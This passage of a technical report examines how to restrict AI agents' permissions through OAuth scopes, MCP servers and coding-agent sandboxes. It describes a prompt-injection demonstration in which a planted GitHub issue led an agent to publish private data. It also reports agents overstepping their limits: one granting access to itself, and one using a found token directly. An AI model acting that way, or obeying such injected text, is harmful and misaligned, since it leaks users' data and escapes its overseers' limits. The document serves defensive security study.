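The program can also miss the narrowest choice if the cost is a plain count of methods. The total of 7 counts "get draft" twice, since both scopes allow it. Suppose all three scopes also allowed two more methods, such as listing drafts and viewing the account's profile. The pair would then have a cost of 5 + 6 = 11 and `modify` a cost of 10, so MiniScope would request `modify`, even though it allows 10 different methods and the pair allows only 8. Counting each method once would fix this, and Zhu and colleagues say developers can substitute another cost.

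The number of methods a scope allows also does not show how much data those methods can reach. In Google Calendar, `events.readonly` covers events on all of the user's calendars, while `events.owned.readonly` covers only those on calendars the user owns. MiniScope ranks `events.owned.readonly` as broader because more methods accept it. If either scope would cover a plan, MiniScope would therefore request `events.readonly`, which gives access to all the calendars. It also ranks `events.owned.readonly` the same as `events.public.readonly`, although a person's own calendar is usually more private than a public one. AC4A, by contrast, includes the resource in every permission, such as calendar events in a given year.

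### Enforcement and measured costs

MiniScope runs between the agent and the services and holds the user's real tokens. The agent submits its planned calls, and MiniScope determines which additional scopes they need. It then prompts the user to refuse each scope or allow it once, for the session or always.

The agent receives a session token that works only with MiniScope, so Gmail would reject it if the agent sent it there directly. When the agent makes a request, MiniScope checks it against the granted scopes, replaces the session token with the real one and forwards the request. This protects only the tokens that MiniScope holds, so a token left in a file, like the one at PocketOS, would still work.

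Zhu and colleagues illustrate the protection with an email that tells the agent to delete the message after replying. The agent can only read mail, so its new plan triggers a request for full access, which the user refuses. MiniScope would not stop an injected instruction that needs no new scope, such as one to send the reply to another address when the agent can already send mail.

Researchers tested MiniScope on ten applications: Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Drive, Google Storage, Outlook mail, Outlook calendar, Slack, Zoom, Notion and Dropbox. These vary widely in how finely they divide access. Google Storage has 5 scopes for 81 methods, Gmail has 10 for 79, and Slack has 84 for 247. The researchers used language models to write the test requests because real users' requests were scarce and private.

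The main comparison was with language models that had to pick the scopes themselves from the same plan and documentation. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched MiniScope's answer 70–83% of the time, and two open models did so 20–34% of the time. All five date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better. Because the test treated MiniScope's answer as correct, it could not detect the problems with double counting and calendar data.

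MiniScope calculated the scopes much faster than GPT-5 chose them. For requests that used several applications, the agent took 4.91 seconds on its own, 5.23 seconds with MiniScope and 20.50 seconds when GPT-5 chose the scopes. Using GPT-5 also added about $0.063 to the cost of each request. MiniScope can run on the user's own computer without this fee.

Zhu and colleagues also checked the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. They compared the scopes each connector requested with the smallest set that would support its advertised tools, and found six that asked for too much:

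| Connector | Methods allowed by requested scopes | Methods allowed by MiniScope's choice |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT: Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT: Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT: Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude: Google file storage | 45 | 27 |
| Claude: Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors advertised read-only features but requested permission to change and delete emails and events. Narrower scopes existed in all six cases, so the developers could have requested less access without any change to the services.

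Zhu and colleagues measured permissions, speed and the number of prompts, but not how often MiniScope prevented harm in attacks or whether agents completed fewer tasks with it.

### When a scope covers more than its name

MiniScope relies on services to enforce their scopes as documented, and they don't always do so. DigitalOcean (2025), a cloud hosting company, disclosed that customers could use the endpoint for one type of resource to act on another type without the scope for it. Its example involves tags, which are labels for resources, and virtual servers, which it calls Droplets. A token with `droplet:create` but not `tag:create` could still create a tag, by including it in a request for a new server:

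```
POST /v2/droplets    (with a new tag in the request body)
```

DigitalOcean checked for permission to create servers but not for permission to create tags. A proxy that compared the endpoint with its documented scope would have missed the tag permission too. DigitalOcean also told customers to look for cases where their software viewed, updated or deleted resources without the matching permission, so the gap apparently extended beyond tags.

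In February 2025, the company announced that it would close the gap that April, even for existing tokens. Some customers' software would have stopped working until they created tokens with more scopes. In April, the company changed the plan so that tokens created before the fix would keep their extra access and only newer ones would face the full check. As of July 2026, the notice still described the fix as planned. Customers who want the stricter check on an old token will have to remember to replace it, because their software will keep working with the old one.

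### Permission for one action on one resource

Some cloud services let customers limit a token to individual resources. *Securing non-human identities* (Hutchings, Bouhmad and Varley) describes how Cloudflare, which provides security and hosting for websites, uses policies that specify who receives access, which actions they may take and which resources they may act on. A policy used to cover a whole account or a single domain, but for some products it can now cover one resource, such as a single application behind the company's login system. These limits suit cases where an administrator knows in advance which resources are needed, but an email agent may need a different message or recipient for every task.

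Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth published as RFC 9396, is designed for requests this specific. The application sends a structured description of the access it wants instead of only a scope name. A draft-only permission for one conversation might look like this:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "mail_draft",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "identifier": "thread-8841"
}]
```

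The standard defines the format, but each service has to define and enforce its own types. `mail_draft` is invented for this example. Google's guide to authorization in Gmail describes only scopes.

Token exchange, defined in RFC 8693, can help a service distinguish an agent's calls from the user's own. An application presents a token that represents the user, and can add one that represents the agent. It receives a new token that can record both identities. The new token can also carry fewer scopes than the original, but the exchange can't limit an agent to drafting emails if the service has no scope that separates drafting from sending.

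In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product developer Vivek Vuppala explains why an agent might need both. His team tested an assistant that could file requests for access to company systems. When a tester mentioned a deadline and an absent owner, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. Vuppala proposes a permission that names the agent, the user and one dashboard, and allows the agent only to submit a single request to view it. The application could then tell that the caller was the agent and not an administrator, and would refuse an attempt to grant access. Neither standard determines what a user should be able to delegate, so the organisation still has to write that policy.

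### Would finer scopes mean more consent screens?

A common objection to finer permissions is that users will face more requests and start approving them without reading. Zhu and colleagues share this concern, so they left checking each call's arguments as an optional extension to MiniScope. Such a check could, for example, allow Slack messages to one channel instead of the whole workspace.

MiniScope instead requests approval for a whole scope at a time. Once a user approves a scope, the agent can use every method it covers, and the approval can last beyond the current task. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use, with fixed rules or a language model standing in for users. MiniScope needed approval for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the simulated user. The language model had to approve four times as many requests when each method needed its own permission.

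Users see fewer prompts partly because the agent has more access than its current task needs. A user who always chooses "Always allow" soon stops seeing prompts, because the agent has collected every scope that its past tasks required. MiniScope carries those scopes into the next task, so an agent asked to read one message also has permission to send messages if an earlier task needed it. Approving scopes for a single session limits this build-up, but the user has to approve them again in the next session.

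The objection applies to permissions that users must approve separately, but finer scopes don't always require extra prompts. If Google offered a draft-only scope, the drafting agent could request it instead of `gmail.compose`. The user would see the same number of consent screens, but the permission would read "manage drafts" instead of "manage drafts and send emails".

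## Typed tools: GitHub's MCP server

GitHub stores software projects in repositories. A repository holds a project's files and their history, along with issues, where people report bugs, and pull requests, where they propose changes. Anyone can read a public repository and normally open an issue in it, but only people with access can see a private one. GitHub's MCP server gives agents named tools for working in both kinds of repository.

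### How a tool call works

1. The client, which is the application running the agent, sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns each tool's name, a description and an input schema, which declares the arguments and their types.
2. The client passes this list to the model, which picks a tool and writes the arguments.
3. The client sends the tool's name and arguments to the server in a `tools/call` request. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, recommends that a person be able to refuse the call first, but does not require it.
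4. The server checks the arguments, makes the matching request to GitHub's API with the user's token, and returns the result. The client adds the result to the text that the model reads.

Here is a shortened definition of the tool for reading a file, with arguments that GitHub (2026) documents in the server's README:

```
{
  "name": "get_file_contents",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
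      "owner": { "type": "string" },
      "repo":  { "type": "string" },
      "path":  { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["owner", "repo"]
  }
}
```

The server can reject a call that leaves out `owner` or gives the number 7 as `repo`. But both of these sets of arguments match the schema:

```
{ "owner": "ana", "repo": "website",  "path": "index.html" }
{ "owner": "ana", "repo": "salaries", "path": "2026.csv" }
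```

As with Railway's volume identifiers, both repository names have the same type. GitHub's API returns the salary file only if the token permits it.

A schema can also limit an argument to certain values. If it listed "website" as the only valid value of `repo`, the server could refuse the second call. GitHub's server works for every GitHub customer, so it can't include such a list, but a company could write one into its own server. The company would still need to handle some tools separately. `search_code`, for example, has no `repo` argument, and the agent puts the repository's name in a free-text query instead.

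MCP calls are easier than GraphQL requests to filter before they reach the server. An example in the July 2026 version of the protocol puts the tool's name in an HTTP header (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so a proxy that decrypts the request can allow `get_file_contents` and refuse `delete_file` without parsing the body. A server can also have clients copy chosen arguments into headers. Filtering by header is safe only if the server rejects calls whose headers and body disagree.

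### The overlap of tools and token

An agent working through the server can perform an operation on a resource if and only if the offered tools cover that operation on that resource and the token permits it.

Suppose Ana's token can read and write ten repositories, but the agent only needs to read one of them. The token allows 20 combinations of repository and action. If the server offers only read tools, 10 remain. If Ana instead uses a token limited to that one repository, 2 remain. With both limits, the agent can only read the repository it needs.

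The overlap applies only to calls through the server. An agent that finds the token and sends it to GitHub's API with curl, as the agent at PocketOS did with Railway's, has all of P. This is a realistic risk with the version of the server that runs on the user's machine, because it takes the token from an environment variable and, according to the README, some applications require users to write the token into a configuration file.

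### Classic and fine-grained tokens

GitHub users can create two kinds of personal access token. Classic tokens have broad scopes and can last forever. One scope, `repo`, covers all data in every private repository the user can access (GitHub, 2022). Fine-grained tokens cover chosen repositories and have more than 50 separate permissions, each of which the user sets to no access, read, or read and write. For example, a user can create a token that only allows reading issues.

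The MCP server's README lists `repo` as the required scope for reading a file, deleting a file and even starring a repository. A classic token that lets an agent read private code also lets it delete that code. The README still lists `repo` under "Minimum scopes".

Fine-grained tokens do not separate every operation either. "Read and write" access to files allows both editing and deleting them, like the write permission in the folder example. Deletion is less serious in Git because the file remains in earlier versions.

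Some users can't switch to fine-grained tokens. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, these tokens don't work for contributing to a public repository where the user isn't a member, or for accessing several organisations at once. A volunteer contributor could use a classic token with the `public_repo` scope, which excludes private repositories. But GitHub's *PAT Scope Filtering* indicates that the MCP server hides its file-writing tools when a classic token lacks the full `repo` scope. A volunteer who wants those tools therefore has a reason to grant the full scope, which also exposes their private repositories.

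### The Invariant Labs demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how an attacker can take advantage of a broad token. The security company's researchers set up an account with several private repositories and a public one for a Pac-Man game. They then opened an issue in the public repository, as any stranger could have done, and put instructions for an agent in it.

The account's owner asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Anthropic's desktop application, to look at the repository's open issues. The agent read the planted issue and followed its instructions. It copied information from the private repositories into a pull request on the public one, where anyone could read it. The leak included the owner's salary and plans to move to South America. Closing the pull request would not have erased copies others had already made.

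The tools and the token allowed every call. The heise online article *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also attributes the leak to prompt injection rather than a bug in the server. By default, the desktop application asks the user to confirm each tool call, but the researchers observe that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

This was a single demonstration on a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times, and it gave no success rate. Invariant Labs also sells a product that guards against such attacks. But the attack needed only a public issue, a broad token and an ordinary request from the user. Even if a newer model resisted the injected text, the token would still permit the same actions.

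The attack needed all three parts of what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. GitHub's server provided all of them.

### Which controls would have limited the harm?

GitHub's server groups its tools into toolsets. GitHub's documentation site lists repositories, issues and pull requests as the default toolsets, which together cover everything the attack needed.

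Users can narrow this selection. GitHub (2025) introduced a setting for choosing individual tools, because someone who only reads files and pull requests would otherwise have to load 27 tools. According to GitHub's *Server Configuration Guide*, users can also exclude tools by name or turn on a read-only mode that overrides every other setting. In public repositories, lockdown mode withholds content written by people without push access (the right to change the files directly).

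| Control | Likely effect on the demonstration |
|---|---|
| Token for the public repository only | The agent can't read the private repositories |
| Read-only mode | The agent reads private data but can't publish it through this server |
| Lockdown mode | The server withholds the stranger's issue if the agent opens it with `issue_read` |
| Excluding `create_pull_request` | Little, because the agent can publish the data with another tool |
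| Removing hidden text | Little, if the instructions are visible |
| Blocking secrets | None for a salary or a moving plan |

The narrow token is the most dependable of these. With it, the injected issue could still have led the agent to damage the public repository, but the agent could not have copied anything from private repositories. However, Ana needs another token, or a wider one, when a task involves both repositories.

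Invariant Labs proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session. A proxy compares the `owner` and `repo` arguments of successive calls and refuses any call that changes them, so the token can still grant access to many repositories. The rule would have stopped the demonstrated attack when the agent moved from the public repository to a private one. It would need an addition to cover `search_code`, which has neither argument.

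Read-only mode blocks the last step, but it also prevents the agent from fixing bugs or answering issues. About 17% of users turn it on, according to a March post by Model Context Protocol (2026). Excluding a single tool protects much less, because an agent without `create_pull_request` could still use `push_files` to put the data in the public repository, or create a new repository with `private` set to false.

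Lockdown mode has a different drawback. Outsiders write many of the bug reports in a public project, and the mode can keep the agent from helping a maintainer with them. The documentation also lists only `issue_read` and `pull_request_read` as affected tools. But `get_file_contents` can read the files in a pull request, including one from a stranger, so instructions in those files might still reach the agent.

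The server also removes invisible characters and hidden text from issues and pull requests by default, so a person who checks an issue before the agent reads it sees the same words as the agent. Another feature blocks passwords and keys in calls that would publish them, but GitHub (2025) warns that it will not stop leaks of other data.

### Why hiding a tool is not enough

A model normally chooses from the tools on its list, but a client can send any name in a `tools/call` request. If a server removes `delete_file` from the list but still carries out calls to it, a short script can delete files. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that scripted clients can bypass this kind of list filtering. The MCP specification allows the list to depend on the caller's scopes, but it separately requires servers to implement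 access controls.

GitHub's server hides some tools, but only for convenience. With a classic token, it looks up the token's scopes and hides tools that need scopes the token lacks. If the lookup fails, it shows every tool. This creates no security hole, because GitHub's API still refuses calls that the token doesn't permit. With a fine-grained token, the server shows every tool and relies on the API to refuse calls that aren't permitted.

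If the token allows writes, the API will accept them, so in read-only mode the MCP server has to block them. According to the README, the server skips write tools in this mode even if a user requests them by name, which suggests that a direct call would fail too. But in the hosted version, the client turns the mode on with a header or a special address. Anyone who holds the token can connect without either, and so can an agent that can edit the client's configuration. With a read-only token, the API would reject writes however the client connected.

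The protocol also prohibits a server from changing its tool list as a side effect of earlier requests on the same connection, so the server can't remove its write tools from the list after an agent reads a stranger's issue. Instead, the client could stop offering those tools to the model, or the server could keep them on the list and refuse the calls.

### Authorization and requests for more scopes

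The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. It describes an OAuth-based process for servers that clients reach over HTTP. Servers that communicate directly with a program on the same machine should instead take credentials from their environment, which can leave a token where the agent can read it.

Under the HTTP rules, a client must specify which server it wants a token for. That server must reject tokens issued for any other server and must not pass them on. A payment server that follows the rules would therefore reject a token stolen from a calendar server.

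The client also has to send its token with every request. The July 2026 version removed sessions from the protocol, so a server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping basket, gives the client an identifier to send back later. The specification calls this identifier "a name, not a capability", meaning that the server should check the caller's permission each time instead of relying on the identifier alone. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires the same check. But on a server without authorization, anyone with the identifier can use the basket, so the specification recommends identifiers that are hard to guess and eventually expire.

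An agent can start with few scopes and ask for more as it works. If a call needs a scope that the token lacks, the server should refuse it with a response like this:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope", scope="files:write"
```

The client then asks the user to approve the missing scope, obtains a new token and tries the call again. GitHub's hosted server supports this for users who connect through OAuth.

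This process, called step-up authorization, starts with a small grant, but permissions build up over a session. When the client requests a new scope, it is supposed to request its earlier scopes too, so that later calls don't fail. Permissions build up in a similar way when a MiniScope user keeps choosing "Always allow". The initial grant can also be too large. If a server doesn't specify which scopes a client needs, the client requests every scope on the server's list of supported ones. That list is supposed to contain only the basics, but a careless developer could put everything on it.

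Step-up authorization also applies only to missing permissions. WorkOS, which sells login software, gives the example of an agent that calls `delete_production_database` with a scope the user granted three hours earlier. Because the token already includes the required scope, the protocol gives the server no standard way to require a person to confirm the deletion.

Clients also have to support adding scopes after the initial consent. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a user of the coding tool Cursor reported having to log out and repeat the whole consent process to add a scope. Users who face this have a reason to approve every scope at the start.

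### Tool annotations are hints

A server can attach annotations to a tool to describe how it behaves. The protocol defines four that bear on risk:

| Annotation | Question it answers | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Could its changes destroy something? | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
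| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside people or systems? | Yes |

These annotations don't restrict what a tool can do. A dishonest or badly written server could mark a tool as read-only even though it deletes files, so the specification requires clients to distrust annotations unless they trust the server. The protocol's maintainers recommend sandboxes and network controls for any restriction that must be guaranteed.

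With a trusted server, annotations can still reduce the number of prompts. A client might run read-only tools without asking and show a warning before destructive ones. Railway hopes clients will show such a warning before running its tool for committing changes. The cautious defaults treat a tool without annotations as potentially destructive, but many servers leave annotations out, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

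Even an accurate annotation describes only one tool. In the Invariant Labs demonstration, the attacker's instructions reached the agent through a tool that reads issues. That tool is read-only, so a client could reasonably run it without asking the user for approval. GitHub and OpenAI have proposed annotations for trust and sensitivity, which could let a client detect that an agent has read untrusted text and require approval before the agent sends anything out. As of April 2026, the Model Context Protocol project still listed the proposal as a draft.

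### Running code instead of listing tools

Tool definitions take up space in the model's context, the text it can consider at one time. Developers measure this text in tokens, which are unrelated to the tokens used as credentials. The definitions from one server can use tens of thousands of tokens before the agent starts work, according to Gradient Flow's *What happens when your agent can touch money*. GitHub found that loading three to ten popular tools instead of the default toolsets reduced context use by about 60–90%.

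Merging tools also saves space, but it can make permissions coarser. GitHub (2026) replaced its tools for managing projects with three, `projects_list`, `projects_get` and `projects_write`, and saved about 23,000 units. Read-only mode still works because reading and writing remain separate. But `projects_write` both adds and updates project items, so a rule that lets an agent add items but not update them must now check the arguments as well as the tool's name.

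Cloudflare and Anthropic have published designs that go further. The agent looks up the functions it needs and writes a program that calls them, which runs in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and network addresses the program can reach. Cloudflare's server for its API has only two tools, one to search the API's description and one to run code. In Anthropic's design, the agent browses tool definitions as files and opens only the relevant ones.

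Suppose Ana wants to count the open bug reports in 40 repositories. With ordinary tools, the model would have to request and read at least 40 lists of issues. With code, it can write a program like this:

```
total = 0
for repo in my_repos:
    total += len(list_issues(repo, label="bug", state="open"))
print(total)
```

The lists stay in the sandbox and only the total enters the model's context. This also gives some protection against prompt injection, because the model never reads the text of the issues. The protection would disappear if the program printed the issue titles.

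The client, however, now handles a single call to a tool that runs code, with the program as a string. If Ana approves that tool by name, she approves every function the program can call. Filtering by name has the same problem as filtering by Railway's GraphQL address, because the name is the same whether the program counts issues or deletes files. Annotations don't help either, because the same tool is harmless with one program and destructive with another.

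The check has to happen each time the program calls a function that reaches outside the sandbox. Checking the program before it runs is not reliable, because it may choose a function or repository only after reading some data. A gateway between the sandbox and GitHub can hold the token, examine each call's function name and arguments, and refuse anything the rules don't allow. For Ana's count, it would permit `list_issues` on her 40 repositories and nothing else. The sandbox must also block other network access and contain no token, or the program could bypass the gateway and call GitHub directly. Ana needs to set the gateway's rules in advance, because one short program can make hundreds of calls and she could not review a prompt for each.

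## The command line: rules and sandboxes for coding agents

A command line gives an agent access to every program on the machine, rather than the one named function a typed tool provides. An agent with a shell, the program that reads typed commands and starts other programs, can compile code, search thousands of files, query a database or install more software. Everything it starts normally runs under the user's account, with access to the user's files, network connection and stored credentials. This is the ambient authority that Miller and colleagues described.

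Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that do much of their work through a shell. In slides on agent permissions, UT Austin divides these agents' controls into limits on what the agent can access and rules for when it must ask for approval. Codex has a setting for each, `sandbox_mode` and `approval_policy`. In Claude Code, a sandbox limits what commands can access and permission rules determine which commands need approval, although a rule can also block a tool or file outright. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a controlled study of rules that users write themselves, Yan (2026) similarly describes Codex as combining approval modes, fixed policies and an operating-system sandbox.

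### Rules for commands, paths and domains

Claude Code has three kinds of rule. Allow rules let an action run without approval, ask rules force a prompt, and deny rules block the action. Anthropic documents rules for tools, commands, paths and domains:

| Rule | What it covers |
|---|---|
| `Bash(npm test *)` | Shell commands that begin with `npm test` |
| `Read(./secrets/**)` | Reading files in the `secrets` folder |
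| `WebFetch(domain:example.com)` | Fetching pages from example.com |
| `mcp__github__get_*` | GitHub tools whose names begin with `get_` |

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides. A narrow allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. If Ana denies `aws *`, which covers commands for Amazon's cloud service, an allow rule for `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files, has no effect. This order lets a company block something even if a project's own settings allow it. But Ana can't use these rules to block everything on AWS except listing files, so she would have to allow the listing command and decide about the others as they come up.

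Developers often share settings files with their code, so a project can contain allow rules that a stranger wrote. Claude Code ignores these until the user confirms that they trust the folder. It applies deny and ask rules from the same file immediately, because they can only restrict the agent.

If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the command and the permission mode. Read-only commands on a fixed list, such as `ls` and `grep`, normally run without approval. Most others need the user's approval in Manual mode and a second model's approval in auto mode, but run without approval in `bypassPermissions` mode. According to Anthropic's November documentation, current versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan, so enterprise customers no longer have to opt in. When a script runs Claude Code with nobody present, the session starts in Manual mode instead, and Claude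 Code refuses any call that needs approval unless the script's author has set up a way to grant it.

### One command through both layers

Suppose Ana asks Claude Code, in Manual mode, to fix a bug in a JavaScript project. The agent edits a file and wants to run the project's tests. With the sandbox off, which is the default, this happens:

1. The model calls the shell tool with the text `npm test`.
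2. Claude Code compares this text with its rules. In a new project nothing matches, and the command isn't on the read-only list.
3. Claude Code shows Ana the command. She can approve it once, refuse it, switch to auto mode, or choose not to see the question again for `npm test *`. This last choice saves an allow rule for future sessions in the same repository.
4. The tests run under Ana's account and can do anything she can do.

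If a test overwrites a file in her home folder, no rule applies, because Claude Code checked only the command that started the tests.

Anthropic's guide to the sandbox describes what changes when Ana turns it on and keeps its default settings:

1. Claude Code checks for deny rules and for ask rules about this particular command. If none matches, it runs the tests without a prompt.
2. The operating system starts `npm` inside a boundary, which also applies to every process that `npm` starts.
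3. The tests can write to the project folder and a temporary folder. The operating system refuses most other writes.
4. The tests have no direct network connection. Their requests go through a proxy on Ana's machine, which compares the hostname with a list of allowed ones. The list starts empty, so Claude Code asks Ana about the first host a test tries to reach.
5. If the command fails because of these limits, the agent may try to run it again outside the sandbox.

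In Manual mode, Ana would normally see a prompt before the retry in step 5. But if she has saved the allow rule for `npm test *`, that rule also approves the retry, and the tests run outside the sandbox with her full access. A setting turns off these retries.

If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. This default is harder to justify, since under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusing access by default, Claude Code would stop instead. Administrators can require it to stop.

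### Why a command is a poor unit of permission

The tool name `delete_file` describes an operation, but `npm test` only tells `npm` to look up the word "test" in a project file and run whatever it finds there. The entry could be either of these:

```
"test": "jest"
"test": "npm run reset-db && jest"
```

Jest is a program that runs tests. In the second version, a developer has added a step that empties the test database before Jest runs. The database's address may come from an environment variable, a setting that appears in neither the command nor the project file. Ana's rule matches the same eight characters whether the variable points to a staging copy, where the step is harmless, or to production, where it erases customer data.

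When Ana saves the rule, she therefore grants a set of operation–resource pairs that changes whenever anyone edits the project file or the settings around it, and the agent's job includes editing project files.

The shell is also a programming language, with variables, conditions and loops. A command can assemble another command while it runs, so the text that Claude Code checks may not contain the operation that finally runs. Claude Code partly addresses this by splitting chained commands and requiring approval for each part that needs it. If Ana approves `git status && npm test` for future use, the saved rule covers only `npm test`. Claude Code also asks for approval when it can't work out a command's structure.

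Matching rules have still proved incomplete. Anthropic warns that a rule for a shell command "isn't a security boundary around the program", and it calls patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments fragile. A rule against reading a file covers Claude Code's own file tools and the file commands it recognises, but not every program that might open the file. Anthropic directs users to the sandbox for restrictions that must hold.

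Allow rules more often fail by covering too much. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one allow rule for the shell by June 2026. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because an interpreter runs any program it receives. Auto mode ignores these broad rules because they would let commands skip its reviewer.

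### What the sandbox lets through

The sandbox's limits apply to running processes rather than to the command's text, so they hold whatever `npm test` turns out to do. But the sandbox restricts only where a command can act, not what the command does there.

| | Permission rules | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement point | Claude Code, before an action | The operating system and a proxy, during a command |
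| Applies to | Nearly every tool | Shell commands and the processes they start |
| Smallest unit | A command's text, a path or a domain | A path, or a host and port |
| Default | Most changes need approval | Off |

Suppose the agent needs to read deployment logs from Railway, so Ana allows the host of Railway's API. The proxy will then also pass a request to delete a volume, because by default it checks only the hostname, and the rest of the request is encrypted. Allowing a host therefore allows every operation that the agent's credentials permit there.

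The same applies to GitHub, where an agent can download a library or publish a private file. Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can let data leak. A company can substitute its own proxy, which decrypts and inspects the traffic. That proxy could distinguish a read from a deletion only if someone has programmed it to interpret each service's requests.

Reading is much less restricted than writing. By default, sandboxed commands can read almost every file on the computer, including those that hold credentials, so the sandbox alone would not have hidden a token like the one at PocketOS. Users can list files and environment variables to block, but Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to block.

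They can also mask a credential by giving the command a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value in requests to approved hosts. A test script can then authenticate without holding the real token, so injected instructions can't make the script leak it. Masking doesn't narrow what the token permits, however, so a command with a masked Railway token could still delete a volume.

A sandbox has to restrict both file access and network connections. If commands could read Ana's keys and connect to any host, they could leak the keys. If they could connect only to approved hosts but write to any file, they could change programs that later run outside the sandbox, or the settings those programs use.

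Some parts of a session are outside the sandbox from the start. Claude Code's file tools follow the permission rules instead, and MCP servers on Ana's machine run with her full access. For users who want a single boundary, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container.

Some ordinary development tools, such as Docker, don't work in the sandbox. Most database clients can't connect even to an allowed host because they don't use the proxy. Users can exempt particular commands, which then run with full access. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance.

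### How much attention do prompts get?

One of the sandbox's main attractions is that it reduces permission prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut them by 84% in the company's internal use. The figure doesn't measure harm, and Anthropic doesn't report how many developers or what kinds of work it covers.

Users may not think much about the remaining prompts. By August 2026, they were approving 97% of them, up from the 93% that Anthropic had reported earlier. In contrast, they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work. Even careful users would probably show some of this difference, because most commands are harmless, while a plan gives the user a real choice about the task.

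Anthropic tested their attention more directly in an experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

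Auto mode's reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that a person had approved. People blocked 6 that the reviewer allowed, and both allowed the remaining 110.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the drop during long sessions, since the stakes were the same at the start.

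### The reviewer behind auto mode

Auto mode's reviewer normally checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. It doesn't check file reads and edits inside the project, partly because the user can inspect and reverse those edits with version control.

In the first design Anthropic described, the reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or its tool results. The agent therefore can't argue for a bad action, and an injected instruction on a web page doesn't reach the reviewer directly. The drawback is that the reviewer lacks context. If the agent tries to cancel job 123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that number in a list or made it up.

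Review has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at length about only what the first flagged. After a block, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the user.

Anthropic measured the share of harmless actions that the reviewer blocks (the false positive rate) and the share of dangerous actions that it allows (the false negative rate).

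| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls by staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed, from 52 real cases of an overeager agent | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions allowed, from 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the unnecessary blocks, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR", which doesn't authorise replacing the branch's history on the server.

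The reviewer used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in these measurements and now uses Claude Sonnet 5 by default. In a later test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, added synthetic attacks to real coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of the attacks before Anthropic made changes and 7% afterwards. Among attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed.

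Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the two groups may have differed in their users and tasks, and a model graded the harm. According to the announcement, auto mode users on business plans also ship about 25% more pull requests, but this may be because productive teams adopted auto mode sooner.

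Codex has a comparable feature, Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against 72 prompt injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The results for Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, were:

- 19.03% of attacks succeeded with Full Access, which has no reviewer.
- 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review.

None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so auto mode had little to prevent. Codex's two figures are better evidence of what a reviewer can add. The test used Codex as it was in July 2026, and OpenAI has since changed Auto-review. It also used a browser connection built for the study, so the rates don't apply to shell commands.

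Automatic reviewers are less predictable than rules. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents, including Codex, in May and June 2026. They concluded that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic reviewers that offered little transparency or control. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

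### Flexibility, ambient authority and disposable machines

The case for giving agents a shell, in spite of all this, is that nobody has to build a tool for each operation in advance. An agent can combine small programs to do something that none of them does alone. This command finds the ten largest files and folders in a project:

```
du -a . | sort -n | tail -10
```

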